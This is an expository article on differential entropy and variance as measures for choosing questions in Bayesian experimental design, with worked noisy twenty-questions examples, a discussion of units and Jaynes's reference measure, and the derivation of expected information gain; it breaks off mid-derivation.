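# Differential entropy and variance as measures for choosing which question to ask

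## Choosing a question by the uncertainty it should remove

Differential entropy and variance both measure uncertainty about a continuous quantity, such as a position or a temperature. Statisticians use them to choose which questions to ask or which experiments to run. When they can choose only a few, they want each one to remove as much uncertainty as possible, so they compare the candidates by how much uncertainty each would leave. Variance, the older and more familiar measure, describes how far the quantity is likely to lie from its average. Differential entropy, which comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures how thinly probability spreads over the possible values.

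The statistician Dennis Lindley applied Shannon's measure to the planning of experiments in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He had in mind experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Statisticians now call the subject optimal experimental design. A closely related problem in machine learning is called active learning, where a program chooses which data points to have labeled.

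### One question and one update

A questioner starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the unknown before any answer. If the unknown is continuous, the prior is a density, and the area under its curve over any range of values is the probability that the unknown lies in that range. After each answer, the questioner uses Bayes' rule to revise the prior into a posterior, which becomes the prior for the next question.

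Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, study a version of the parlor game in which the target is a point and the answers may be wrong. The questioner picks a set A and asks whether the target lies in it. In the simplest case, the target X is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so its density is 1 throughout the interval and the probability that X falls in any subinterval is that subinterval's length. The set A can be the left half, the middle half, or any other union of finitely many intervals.

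Write p for the density before the answer and p(A) for the probability it gives to A. Let f₁(y) be the probability of hearing the answer y when X is in A, and f₀(y) the probability of hearing it when X is not. The updated density is then

f₁(y) p(x) / Z for x inside A, and f₀(y) p(x) / Z for x outside A,

where Z = f₁(y) p(A) + f₀(y) (1 − p(A)) is the probability of hearing y at all.

Suppose that answers are wrong 15% of the time, and that the questioner asks whether X lies in the left half and hears "yes". Then f₁(yes) = 0.85, f₀(yes) = 0.15 and Z = 0.5. The density on the left half rises from 1 to 0.85/0.5 = 1.7, and on the right half it falls to 0.3. The left half now holds 85% of the probability. The density is still uniform within each half, so 0.1 and 0.4 remain equally plausible. If the questioner next asks whether X lies in the first quarter and hears "no", the density becomes 0.46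 on the first quarter, 2.62 on the second and 0.46 on the whole right half. The second quarter now holds 65% of the probability. After each answer the density is still a step function, with some steps raised and others lowered.

The functions f₁ and f₀ together make up the noise channel, the rule that gives the probability of each observed answer for each true answer. When both true answers have the same error rate, as here, the channel is called a binary symmetric channel. Jedynak and colleagues also cover other channels. In an erasure channel, the reply is never wrong but sometimes fails to arrive. In a Z channel, only one of the two true answers can be reported wrongly. The reply can also be a number, scattered around one center when the true answer is yes and around another when it is no.

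All of these channels are memoryless, meaning that the noise in one answer does not depend on earlier questions or answers, so asking the same question again helps. A second "yes" to the left-half question raises the probability of the left half from 85% to 97%. The model does not describe a witness with a false memory, who would repeat the same mistake. The error rate depends only on the true answer and not on how close the target is to the boundary, so "is X below one half?" gets a correct reply as often when the target is at 0.499 as when it is at 0.01. Jedynak and colleagues contrast this with the search for the point where a noisily observed function crosses zero. In that search, the noise is generally worse near the crossing, where the questioner most wants to look.

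### Two numbers for the spread of a distribution

To rank two posteriors by the uncertainty they leave, the questioner has to reduce each curve to a single number. A target known to lie between 0 and 0.1 is clearly better located than one known only to lie between 0 and 1. It is much less obvious how to rank a posterior that fills the left half of that interval against one concentrated in two narrow bands at opposite ends.

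Variance is the average squared distance of the unknown from its mean μ, or E[(X − μ)²]. If an object is hidden in one of four boxes, placed 1, 2, 3 and 4 meters along a wall, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, its mean position is 1.875 meters and its variance is about 1.11 square meters. A uniform distribution on an interval of length L has variance L²/12, so the variance of the target on the unit interval starts at 1/12, or 0.083. The "yes" to the left-half question reduces this to 0.053.

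The Shannon entropy of an unknown with a list of possible values is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th value. For the four boxes, H is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018) recall in *The entropy of lies* that the best strategy to find the value with truthfully answered yes/no questions needs, on average, at least H questions and at most H + 1. For the boxes, the questioner can ask about the most likely one first, then the second, then the third. This takes one question half of the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise, which averages to exactly 1.75.

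If the last box moves from 4 meters to 12, the variance rises from 1.11 to about 12.4 square meters. The entropy stays at 1.75 bits because its formula uses only the probabilities of the boxes, not their positions. For a continuous unknown, an integral over the density replaces the sum, giving the differential entropy h = −∫ p log p, which also doesn't depend on position. The interpretation in terms of yes/no questions carries over less directly, since no finite number of answers can identify a point on a line exactly.

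Variance and entropy are not the only candidates, and according to Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, there seems to be no universal agreement on what can count as a valid measure of the information in an experiment. One test, adopted by Frankel and Kamenica (2019) in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, accepts a measure of uncertainty if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the truth in some decision problem. Variance and entropy both pass. DeGroot (1984), in *Changes in Utility as Information*, derives both from decision problems, along with a third measure based on the probability of the most likely value. Some other reason is therefore needed to prefer variance or entropy.

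### Averaging over answers not yet heard

The questioner has to choose before hearing the reply, and different replies can leave very different amounts of uncertainty. Suppose they ask whether X lies in the middle half, between 1/4 and 3/4, with the same 15% error rate. A "yes" concentrates the probability near the center and cuts the variance from 0.083 to 0.040. A "no" shifts probability toward the two ends and raises the variance to 0.127. It is therefore sensible to judge the question by the average remaining uncertainty, with each reply weighted by its probability under the current beliefs. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use the same average in their criterion for choosing data points.

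Both replies to the middle-half question have probability one half, and the average variance after the reply is 0.083, the same as before the question. By this measure, the question has an expected gain of zero. The left-half question leaves a variance of 0.053 after either reply, an expected gain of 0.031.

On average, an answer can leave uncertainty unchanged, as it does here, but cannot increase it. DeGroot shows that this holds for variance, entropy and every other measure of this kind, even though a single answer may leave the questioner less certain than before. DeGroot also objects to calling such an answer bad information. An observation that spreads the posterior out shows that the prior was probably concentrated around the wrong value, and a questioner who discarded the observation would be worse off.

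The guarantee holds only under the questioner's own model. Suppose they assume an error rate of 15% when the true rate is 40%. After a "yes" to the left-half question, they will give the left half a probability of 85% instead of the correct 60%, and report a variance of 0.053 instead of 0.081. MacKay, in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), suggests that this reliance on a correct set of hypotheses may be the main weakness of information-based criteria. Posterior variance also depends on having the correct hypotheses.

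### Choosing each question as if it were the last

When there are several questions to ask, the best plan may depend on every possible run of answers. Ten yes/no questions allow 1,024 different runs, and a full plan has to specify the next question at each point in each run. Houlsby and colleagues note that finding the set of data points that minimizes posterior entropy is, in general, NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. People usually use the greedy rule instead, which means choosing each question by its expected immediate gain, as if it were the last, then updating on the answer and repeating.

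The rule can miss a useful question even when answers are perfectly reliable. If the questioner asks first about the middle half and then about the left half, the two answers place X in a known quarter of the interval, and the variance ends at 1/192, or about 0.005. The first question has an expected gain of zero in variance and the second delivers the whole reduction of 0.078, so a greedy questioner who goes by variance would never start with the middle half. This does no harm here, because asking about the left half and then splitting whichever half remains also ends at 1/192, with gains of 0.063 and 0.016. Other problems may have no such substitute, and Jedynak and colleagues remark that people usually treat greedy policies only as heuristics.

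The gains in variance add up to the same total in both orders. DeGroot proves that expected gains over successive answers add up for every measure of this type, so additivity alone is no reason to prefer entropy. Statisticians have sometimes thought additivity was unique to entropy, and DeGroot cites Lindley's 1956 paper as an example. A more suggestive difference is that, with reliable answers, each of these questions lowers the differential entropy by exactly one bit, whichever comes first, while how much a question lowers the variance depends heavily on its place in the sequence.

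### A measure chosen "for its tractability"

Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, study how to learn one person's tastes by repeatedly showing that person a few items and asking for the favorite. A list of numerical features describes each item. The unknown θ is the list of weights that the person places on those features, and the true favorite is the item with the highest weighted sum. The reply passes through a noise channel, so it can differ from the true favorite. Pallone and colleagues propose judging questions by a measure of the posterior's dispersion, which they aim to reduce as much as possible with each question. They choose differential entropy as the measure "for its tractability".

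This reason seems odd at first, because variance is the textbook measure of dispersion and most people who have met it could say roughly what it means. Pallone and colleagues concede later in the same paper that differential entropy "is not intuitive" as a measure of how well one knows someone's preferences. They add a second measure, the probability of wrongly predicting the person's answer to a randomly chosen new question. Other papers also consider more than one measure. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) studies policies that minimize expected entropy, then derives bounds on mean squared error, the quantity that variance tracks. *Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (2014), on finding several objects at once, uses expected entropy as its objective and leaves mean squared error as an alternative for future work.

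Houlsby and colleagues give a reasonable argument for entropy that does not depend on convenience. A learner may not know in advance how the knowledge will be used, or may want it to serve many uses, and an information measure does not require naming one. But they also say that the entropy of a posterior over many parameters is usually intractable to compute. This seems to conflict with Pallone and colleagues' reason for using entropy, which is that it is tractable, but the word has two senses. It can mean that a number is easy to calculate from a given posterior, or that theorems can be proved about the best way to ask. Pallone and colleagues rely mainly on the second sense. Under their assumptions about noise, the greedy rule applied to entropy, which they call entropy pursuit, is optimal for any number of questions.

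With 15% noise, the left-half question lowers the differential entropy of X by 0.39 bits. For the four boxes, a bit corresponded roughly to one yes/no question still to ask. Finding the exact position of a point on a line would take infinitely many such questions, so the 0.39 bits must measure something else.

The middle-half question lowers the entropy by 0.39 bits, as the left-half question does, because either one leaves a density of 1.7 on half of the interval and 0.3 on the other half, and differential entropy does not depend on where those halves lie. The expected reduction in variance, however, is 0.031 for the left-half question and zero for the middle-half question. The two questions are equally useful to someone who plans to search the likely places one by one, since both leave 85% of the probability in half of the interval. But the middle-half question does not help someone who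 must name a single value and is judged by squared error, because the best guess is still one half whatever the answer.

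## Differential entropy and its units

For an unknown X with density p, the differential entropy is

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx,

which is the average of −log p(X) over the possible values of X. Since −log p is small where the density is high, h is low when the probability sits in a short stretch. The target on the unit interval starts with density 1 throughout, and since log 1 = 0, its entropy is zero. The noisy "yes" to the left-half question lowers it to −(0.85 log₂ 1.7 + 0.15 log₂ 0.3), or −0.39 bits.

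Both numbers look wrong to anyone who knows only discrete entropy, which is never negative and is zero only when the value is certain. Here the entropy is zero even though the target could be anywhere in the interval. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the continuous version by analogy with the discrete one, and Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, complained that the resulting expression "is not the result of any derivation". But differential entropy has a precise relation to discrete entropy, which explains the odd values.

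### Cutting the line into cells

Suppose the questioner doesn't need the exact value of X and only wants to know which cell of a ruler it falls in, where every cell has width Δ. The probability of a cell is the area under p across it. If p is continuous within the cell, there is a point xᵢ in the cell where p equals its average height, so the cell's probability is exactly p(xᵢ)Δ. The discrete entropy of the cell number is therefore

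H = −Σ p(xᵢ)Δ log[p(xᵢ)Δ] = −Σ p(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ) Δ − log Δ.

The second step splits the logarithm of the product and uses the fact that the cell probabilities add up to 1. As the cells shrink, the remaining sum approaches the integral that defines h, so for small Δ

H ≈ h(X) − log Δ.

Suppose X is uniform over 2 meters. With cells 1 meter wide, there are two cells and H is 1 bit. With half-meter cells, H is 2 bits, and with 200 centimeter cells, H is 7.64 bits. Each halving of the cells adds one bit, because it takes one more yes/no question to find the right cell. If the cell width Δ is in meters, H + log₂ Δ is 1 bit in each case, which is the differential entropy of X.

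The term −log Δ grows without limit as the cells shrink, and it is the same for every density. Garner (2018), in *One-shot information-theoretical approaches to fluctuation theorems*, points out that the infinity makes sense, because seeing one exact value out of a continuum would be infinitely surprising. Removing this term leaves the differential entropy.

Garner also explains the subtraction. A uniform distribution of length 1, divided into cells of width Δ, has 1/Δ cells and a discrete entropy of −log Δ. So h measures how much more entropy X has than this uniform distribution. The choice of unit length sets the zero of h, which is a convention like sea level for altitude.

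*Measuring the Complexity of Continuous Distributions* (2015) expresses the same relation in terms of description length, with about h + n bits needed on average to describe X to an accuracy of n bits. If X is uniform between 0 and 1/8, h is −3 bits. The first three binary digits of X after the point are then always zero, so describing X to n binary places takes only n − 3 further digits. The entropy of −3 bits means that X needs three fewer digits than a variable uniform between 0 and 1 described to the same accuracy.

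*Variations on a Theme by Massey* (2021) proves the approximation for densities that are continuous within each cell and have a well-defined h. These conditions are enough on a bounded range, but on an unbounded range the cell entropy can be infinite while h is finite. *Entropic Compressibility of Lévy Processes* (2020) therefore follows Alfréd Rényi in also requiring that the whole-number part of X have finite entropy. For example, suppose a density equals 1 on one short interval in each of the unit cells numbered 2, 3, 4 and so on, and 0 elsewhere. The interval in cell n has length proportional to 1/(n log² n), scaled so that the lengths add up to 1. Then h is zero, but the entropy of the cell number is infinite, and dividing the cells further cannot lower it. Rounding off the corners makes the density continuous without changing this outcome. The standard densities below do not have this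 problem.

*On Measure Theoretic definitions of Generalized Information Measures and Maximum Entropy Prescriptions* warns against assuming that h inherits the properties of the discrete entropies, since it is not their limit. Shannon checked several of these properties and found that most also hold for h. The joint entropy of two unknowns is at most the sum of their separate entropies, with equality only if they are independent. Learning one of them cannot raise the average entropy of the other, and among distributions confined to a given range, the uniform one has the largest entropy. However, h has no absolute zero and can be negative.

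### Two kinds of unit

The base of the logarithm determines the unit of entropy. Base 2 gives bits and base e gives nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Changing the base multiplies every entropy by the same positive factor, so it doesn't change which distributions have positive, negative or zero entropy.

If X is a position in meters, its density p(x) has the unit "per meter", because p(x) dx is a probability and has no unit. Differential entropy uses the logarithm of this density, which is meaningless unless we fix the unit and take the logarithm of the number alone. *Information Theory and Point Processes* (2022) calls differential entropy undefined when X has units. It says that any measure of information must at least keep the same value after a conversion from metric to English units.

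Differential entropy fails that test. The uniform distribution over 2 meters has a density of 0.5 per meter and an entropy of 1 bit. The same distribution in centimeters has a density of 0.005 per centimeter and an entropy of 7.64 bits, although nobody's knowledge of the length has changed. Switching from meters to centimeters adds log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, to the entropy of any distribution of a single length. In *The Principle of Minimum Justified Correlation*, a draft paper on entropy and quantum mechanics, Van Drie (2026) calls this dependence on units a "disqualifying defect".

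The differential entropy in centimeters matches the discrete entropy of the centimeter cells, 7.64 bits, because log Δ is zero when the cells are one unit wide. In general, the differential entropy in a given unit is roughly the ordinary entropy of X rounded to the nearest unit, as long as the density changes little over that distance. A differential entropy in centimeters is therefore roughly the number of yes/no questions needed to locate X to within a centimeter.

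Garner fixes this by writing the reference length into the formula. With a reference of width k, the entropy becomes −∫ p log(k p) dx. The product k p has no unit, so the logarithm is well defined, and the result depends on k but not on whether k is written as 1 meter or 100 centimeters. The uniform distribution over 2 meters has an entropy of 1 bit relative to a meter and 2 bits relative to half a meter. For energies, Garner suggests setting k to the typical size of thermal fluctuations at the temperature in question. Someone looking for a buried pipe might use the width of the trench they can dig.

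### The entropies of four common densities

For a uniform density on a stretch of length L, −log p equals log L everywhere, so h = log L. For a normal density with mean zero and standard deviation σ, taking natural logarithms gives

−ln p(x) = ln(√(2π) σ) + x²/(2σ²).

The average of x² is σ², so the last term averages to 1/2 and h = ln(√(2πe) σ). In bits this is 2.05 + log₂ σ. An exponential density with mean a, a common model for waiting times, has −ln p(x) = ln a + x/a, so h = ln a + 1. The Cauchy density, γ/[π(γ² + x²)], looks like a normal curve with much heavier tails. Its parameter γ is the distance from the peak to the point where the density is half as high. Its −ln p(x) is ln(πγ) + ln(1 + x²/γ²), and the second term averages to ln 4, so h = ln(4πγ).

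| Density | Differential entropy in bits | Entropy is zero when | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, length L | log₂ L | L = 1 | L²/12 |
| Normal, standard deviation σ | 2.05 + log₂ σ | σ ≈ 0.24 | σ² |
| Exponential, mean a | 1.44 + log₂ a | a ≈ 0.37 | a² |
| Cauchy, half-width γ | 3.65 + log₂ γ | γ ≈ 0.08 | undefined |

Every entropy in the table is a constant plus the logarithm of the scale. The constant depends on the shape of the density, and doubling the scale adds one bit whatever the shape. Within the uniform, normal or exponential family, entropy and variance therefore rank distributions by uncertainty in the same order. The rankings can differ when the shapes differ. For example, at a variance of 1, the normal has an entropy of 2.05 bits, the uniform 1.79 and the exponential 1.44.

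The Cauchy density has no variance because its tails are too heavy for the average squared distance to be finite. Its entropy is finite because the logarithm grows so slowly that remote values contribute little to the average. A questioner whose posterior has such tails can still compute an entropy, but it indicates little about how far away the unknown might be.

### Zero, negative and infinite values

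A normal posterior with a standard deviation of 24 centimeters has an entropy of about zero when position is measured in meters. Zero entropy means that the object's position is as uncertain as under a uniform distribution one meter long, not that it is known. If the next answers shrink the standard deviation to 12 centimeters, the entropy falls to about −1 bit, and the change of sign has no special significance. In centimeters, the same two posteriors have entropies of about 6.6 and 5.6 bits.

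Differential entropy can be negative only if the density exceeds 1 somewhere, as it does after the noisy "yes". A density can exceed 1 because only the areas under it are probabilities.

*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) takes the stricter view that a measure of information should be neither negative nor dependent on units, and that differential entropy is therefore not meaningful by itself. (Some axiomatic accounts of uncertainty also require non-negative values.) The paper prefers an extension from rate-distortion theory, the smallest number of bits needed to reconstruct X to within a stated average error. For a normal X with standard deviation σ and an allowed root-mean-square error d smaller than σ, this is log₂(σ/d) bits. If σ is 1 meter and d is 10 centimeters, the result is 3.32 bits in any unit of length. If d is as large as σ, no bits are needed, because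 guessing the mean is accurate enough. The drawback is that someone has to state the error they will tolerate, much as Garner's formula needs a reference width.

As a uniform distribution shrinks toward a point, its length L tends to zero and its entropy, log L, tends to minus infinity. A point mass has no density, so the integral does not strictly apply, but by the usual convention its entropy is minus infinity. This agrees with the cell picture: once X is certain, its cell entropy is zero at every width, and subtracting an infinite term leaves minus infinity. The entropy also tends to minus infinity if only part of the probability, however small, collapses onto a point while the rest stays spread over a bounded range.

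With two unknowns, the entropy can fall to minus infinity while each of them separately remains as uncertain as ever. Van Drie works out the case of two normal variables, each with variance 1 and with correlation R. In bits, their joint entropy is

h(X, Y) = 4.09 + ½ log₂(1 − R²).

At R = 0 the density is a round hill over the plane. As R approaches 1 the hill narrows into a ridge along the diagonal, and in the limit all the probability lies on a line, which has no area. The entropy is 2.90 bits at R = 0.9 and 1.27 bits at R = 0.99. It passes zero near R = 0.998 and is −2.05 bits at R = 0.9999. X and Y are each normal with variance 1 at every value of R. As R approaches 1, the questioner learns that the two are almost equal, and the gain measured by entropy grows without limit.

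### Effective length

Undoing the logarithm makes differential entropy easier to interpret. If h is in bits, 2 to the power h is the length of the interval on which a uniform distribution has the same entropy as X. Jedynak and colleagues call this the "length of X", but "effective length" is a clearer name.

Effective length has the same unit as X. For the uniform distribution over 2 meters, the entropy is 1 bit when X is measured in meters, which gives an effective length of 2¹ = 2 meters. In centimeters the entropy is 7.64 bits, which gives 2^7.64, or 200 centimeters. These lengths are the same, so the two entropies don't conflict. An entropy of zero corresponds to an effective length of one unit, a negative entropy to less than one unit, and minus infinity to a length of zero. A fall of one bit halves the effective length, whatever the starting entropy. The "yes" to the left-half question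 lowers the entropy from zero to −0.39 bits and the effective length from 1 to 0.76, so by this measure the answer has ruled out about a quarter of the interval.

*Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) gives a more general reason to think of h as the logarithm of a length. Together, n independent copies of X, with n large, form one point in n-dimensional space. The logarithm of the joint density at that point is the sum of n terms log p(xᵢ). By the law of large numbers, this sum is very likely to be close to −nh, so the joint density is roughly 2 to the power −nh almost everywhere the point is likely to land. The total probability of this region is nearly 1, so its volume must be about 2 to the power nh. A cube of that volume has sides of length 2 to the power h, which is the effective length of X.

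That argument concerns many copies, but a questioner usually has one unknown to find. A single X can fall outside an interval of the effective length. For a normal variable, the effective length is 4.13σ, and the central interval of that length contains X with a probability of 96%. For the exponential density, the most likely interval of length 2.72a contains 93% of the probability, and for the Cauchy density, the most likely interval of length 12.57γ contains 90%. Because these percentages are similar, the effective length is a fair guide, for common shapes, to the length a search would have to cover.

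Entropy does not depend on position, so the effective length can be split between separate intervals. A posterior that is uniform on two bands, from 0 to 0.05 and from 0.95 to 1, has an effective length of 0.1. With two unknowns, 2 to the power h is an effective area, and a long thin strip can have as small an area as a compact patch.

### Changing the variable

Converting meters to centimeters is the simplest case of a more general change. Let Y = g(X), where g is smooth and one-to-one, and write g′ for its derivative. A short interval of length dx around x becomes an interval of length |g′(x)| dx around g(x). It holds the same probability as before, so the density of Y at g(x) is p(x)/|g′(x)|. Taking minus the logarithm and averaging gives

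h(Y) = h(X) + E[log |g′(X)|].

The extra term is the average logarithm of the factor by which g stretches the line. Adding a constant to every value stretches nothing, so the entropy stays the same. Multiplying every value by a adds log |a|, which is the 6.64 bits found earlier when converting meters to centimeters. With several unknowns, the Jacobian (the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives) replaces g′ and gives the factor by which the change stretches volumes. Rotating the axes preserves volume, so it does not change the entropy.

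When g is nonlinear, the amount of stretching varies with x, which can reverse the ranking of two posteriors. Suppose one posterior for the side of a square plot of land is uniform between 1 and 3 meters, and another is uniform between 9 and 10 meters. The entropy of the side is 1 bit under the first and 0 bits under the second, so the second is less uncertain. If we describe the plot by its area instead, g(x) = x² and g′(x) = 2x. The entropies become 2.93 bits and 4.25 bits, so the first is now less uncertain. The ranking reverses because a given range of sides covers a wider range of areas when the plot is large. The second posterior's one-meter range of sides, for example, becomes a 19-square-meter range of areas.

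Variance has the same weakness. Converting from meters to centimeters multiplies it by 10,000, and switching from side to area reverses the ranking of the plots. The variance of the side is 0.33 square meters for the small plot and 0.083 for the large one, while the variance of the area is about 5.4 meters to the fourth power for the small plot and 30 for the large one. If dependence on the variable disqualifies entropy, it also disqualifies variance. People tend to object to it less in variance, perhaps because variance is stated with its unit and nobody expects an error in meters to equal an error in square meters.

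Shannon conceded from the start that entropy measures randomness in an absolute way only in the discrete case. In the continuous case, he wrote, the measurement is "relative to the coordinate system". The coordinates act as an assumed standard that gives equal weight to equal small volumes, and the scale of measurement sets an arbitrary zero. He still thought the concept was as important for continuous quantities as for discrete ones, because information rates and channel capacities depend on the difference between two entropies. A change of coordinates alters both entropies by the same amount, so their difference is unchanged. The same is true when a questioner compares the expected gains of different questions.

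*Extropy* (2011) credits Shannon with a broader claim, that differential entropy can compare the uncertainty in two densities because a transformation would affect both in the same way. A change of units does affect both in the same way, but other transformations may not. For the two plots, going from side to area adds 1.93 bits to one entropy and 4.25 bits to the other. Shannon made the argument specifically for rates and capacities, where averaging over the possible signals ensures that the added terms match.

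### Jaynes's reference measure

Jaynes tried to repair the definition by taking the limit from the discrete case more carefully. Using equal cells already privileges one variable, since equal cells of side length correspond to unequal cells of area. He therefore supposed that X can take only n values, whose spacing may vary. As n grows, the share of these values in any range approaches the area under a curve m(x) over that range. Jaynes called m(x) the invariant measure, and the construction is known as the limiting density of discrete points.

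Near x, neighboring values are about 1/(n m(x)) apart, so each has a probability of about p(x)/(n m(x)). Putting this into the discrete formula gives

H ≈ log n − ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/m(x)] dx.

The term log n goes to infinity, as −log Δ did, and Jaynes dropped it. What remains is his measure for the continuous case,

H_c = −∫ p(x) log[p(x)/m(x)] dx.

A change of variable divides both p and m by the same factor |g′|, so their ratio at each point and H_c don't change. The logarithm's argument also no longer has a unit. Suppose an object is equally likely to be anywhere in a 2-meter stretch of a 10-meter wall, and m is uniform over the wall. The ratio p/m is 0.5/0.1 in meters and 0.005/0.001 in centimeters, so H_c is −2.32 bits in both units. If the area under m is 1, H_c has a maximum of zero, which it reaches when p equals m. Ordinary differential entropy is the special case in which m is 1 everywhere,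 in whatever unit the questioner is using.

The objection is that someone has to choose m. In the land example, suppose the side is known to lie between 0 and 10 meters. If m is uniform in the side, H_c is −2.32 bits for the small plot and −3.32 for the large one, whether the questioner then computes with sides or with areas. If m is uniform in the area, the values are −3.71 for the small plot and −2.40 for the large one. The formula is invariant once m is chosen, but the choice of m determines which plot is better known. Choosing m in effect means choosing the variable in which equal lengths count equally. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) concludes, "Strictly, there is no Shannon entropy in the continuum". One has to subtract an infinite constant, after which the result can no longer be read as an amount of information, and then use prior knowledge to choose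 the measure.

Jaynes himself asked what determines the proper m(x) when the problem does not come from any obvious limiting process. He observed that, apart from a constant factor, m is the prior that describes complete ignorance of X, a kind of prior statisticians had argued about for two centuries. To find m, he listed the changes that would turn the problem into an equivalent one and required m to have the same form after each of them.

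He considers two observers who want to estimate the rate λ of a random event, and whose watches run at different speeds. If one watch measures every interval as q times as long as the other does, the observers' rates differ by a factor of q. Both observers are equally ignorant of the time scale, so they should use the same function f for their priors. Because they are describing the same events, their priors must also agree with each other, which requires f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q. Only functions proportional to 1/λ satisfy this. With m(λ) = 1/λ, the range from 1 to 2 events per hour has the same weight as the range from 10 to 20, and H_c equals the differential entropy of the natural logarithm of λ. This scale seems sensible for someone who cares about being wrong by a factor of two rather than by a fixed number of events.

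The method narrows the choice of m but does not settle it. Jaynes acknowledges that when a problem has fewer such symmetries than unknown parameters, they only partly determine the prior. For an unknown probability of success θ, his argument leads to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], while Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace had used a uniform prior. Jaynes says that either may be appropriate, depending on whether the questioner already knows that both success and failure are possible. The areas under 1/λ and 1/[θ(1 − θ)] are also infinite, which leaves the constant factor in m undetermined. Doubling m adds one bit to every H_c, so the zero of the scale is again arbitrary.

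One candidate for m, the questioner's prior, requires no new decision. With that choice, −H_c is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Garner describes it as the information gained in replacing a mistaken distribution with the correct one. For the two plots of land, the comparison would then depend on what the questioner believed about the plot before asking, and no longer on whether they had written down its side or its area.

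## Expected information gain and why the choice of scale drops out

The entropy of a posterior depends on the variable and the unit, but a questioner who is choosing between questions needs only a difference between entropies. Expected information gain is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior, with each possible reply weighted by its probability. Let Y be the answer not yet heard, and write h(θ | y) for the entropy of the posterior after the reply y. The gain is

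I(θ; Y) = h(θ) − Σ p(y) h(θ | y),

where the sum runs over the possible replies, or becomes an integral if the reply is a number. For the noisy left-half question, the gain is the 0.39 bits found earlier.

### Other forms of the same quantity

Weighted by the probabilities of the replies, the possible posteriors average back to the prior: Σ p(y) p(θ | y) = p(θ). The prior entropy, −∫ p(θ) log p(θ) dθ, therefore equals −Σ p(y) ∫ p(θ | y) log p(θ) dθ. Subtracting the average posterior entropy gives

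I(θ; Y) = Σ p(y) ∫ p(θ | y) log[p(θ | y)/p(θ)] dθ.

The integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. For densities p and q, this divergence is D(p‖q) = ∫ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q are the same. The expected information gain is therefore also the average divergence of the posterior from the prior.

Since p(y) p(θ | y) is the joint probability p(θ, y), the ratio inside the logarithm equals p(θ, y)/[p(θ) p(y)]. This compares the joint distribution with the one that would hold if the answer had nothing to do with the unknown. Information theorists call the average of its logarithm the mutual information between θ and Y. It treats the two symmetrically, so they can change places:

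I(θ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | θ).

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the reply as the questioner predicts it, and H(Y | θ) is the average entropy the reply would still have for someone who knew θ. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes this form as the expected reduction in predictive uncertainty from observing θ. For the left-half question, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. A 15% error rate leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty even for someone who knows where the target is, so the difference is again 0.39 bits. Houlsby and colleagues use this calculation for models with many parameters because it needs no posterior.

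If the noise is the same for every question, H(Y | θ) is a constant and the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. This strategy is usually called maximum entropy sampling (*Optimal experimental design*, 2024). It fails when some answers are noisier than others. An extreme example is a coin toss, whose result is as hard to predict as any yes/no answer can be but carries no information about the target.

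### Average gains and single answers

The divergence form leads to a short proof that the expected gain is never negative. For every positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1. Putting t = q/p gives

−D(p‖q) = ∫ p ln(q/p) ≤ ∫ (q − p),

and the right-hand side cannot exceed zero because the area under each density is 1. Every divergence is therefore at least zero, and so is their average. The gain is exactly zero only if no reply would change the questioner's beliefs.

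A single reply can still raise the entropy. Suppose the questioner has heard "yes" to the left-half question and asks it again. A second "yes" strengthens the belief in the left half, while a "no" cancels the first answer and makes the density uniform again.

| Second reply | Probability | Fall in entropy (bits) | Divergence from the previous belief (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.745 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
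| No | 0.255 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The surprising "no" has a negative gain when measured by the entropy difference, but by far the larger divergence. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) explain in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* that the entropy difference depends on which distribution is more concentrated. The divergence shows only that the distribution has changed, not which of the two is more informative. The averages of the two measures are equal for Shannon's entropy, but Ebrahimi and colleagues note that the corresponding averages for some generalizations, such as Rényi's, are not always equal.

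### Gains from successive questions

Write h(θ | Y₁) for the average entropy after one answer and h(θ | Y₁, Y₂) for the average after two. Adding and subtracting h(θ | Y₁) splits the total gain into two parts:

h(θ) − h(θ | Y₁, Y₂) = [h(θ) − h(θ | Y₁)] + [h(θ | Y₁) − h(θ | Y₁, Y₂)].

This is the chain rule, usually written I(θ; Y₁, Y₂) = I(θ; Y₁) + I(θ; Y₂ | Y₁). Asking the left-half question twice gains 0.39 + 0.21 = 0.60 bits. A better second question is one that splits both halves, such as whether the target lies in the first or third quarter. Whatever the first answer was, that question has an even chance of a "yes" and gains another 0.39 bits, for a total of 0.78.

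If the noise in each answer is independent of the other answers, a question's expected information gain cannot increase, on average, after another question is answered. The average gain from Y₂ after Y₁ is H(Y₂ | Y₁) − H(Y₂ | θ), and learning Y₁ cannot raise the average entropy of Y₂. Variance reduction does not always have diminishing returns. With reliable answers, as in the earlier example, the left-half question reduces the variance more after the middle-half question than it does on its own.

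### Changing the scale

Suppose the questioner re-expresses the unknown as g(θ), where g is smooth and one-to-one. By the rule for changing variables, the entropy before the answer becomes

h(g(θ)) = h(θ) + E[log |g′(θ)|],

and after the reply y,

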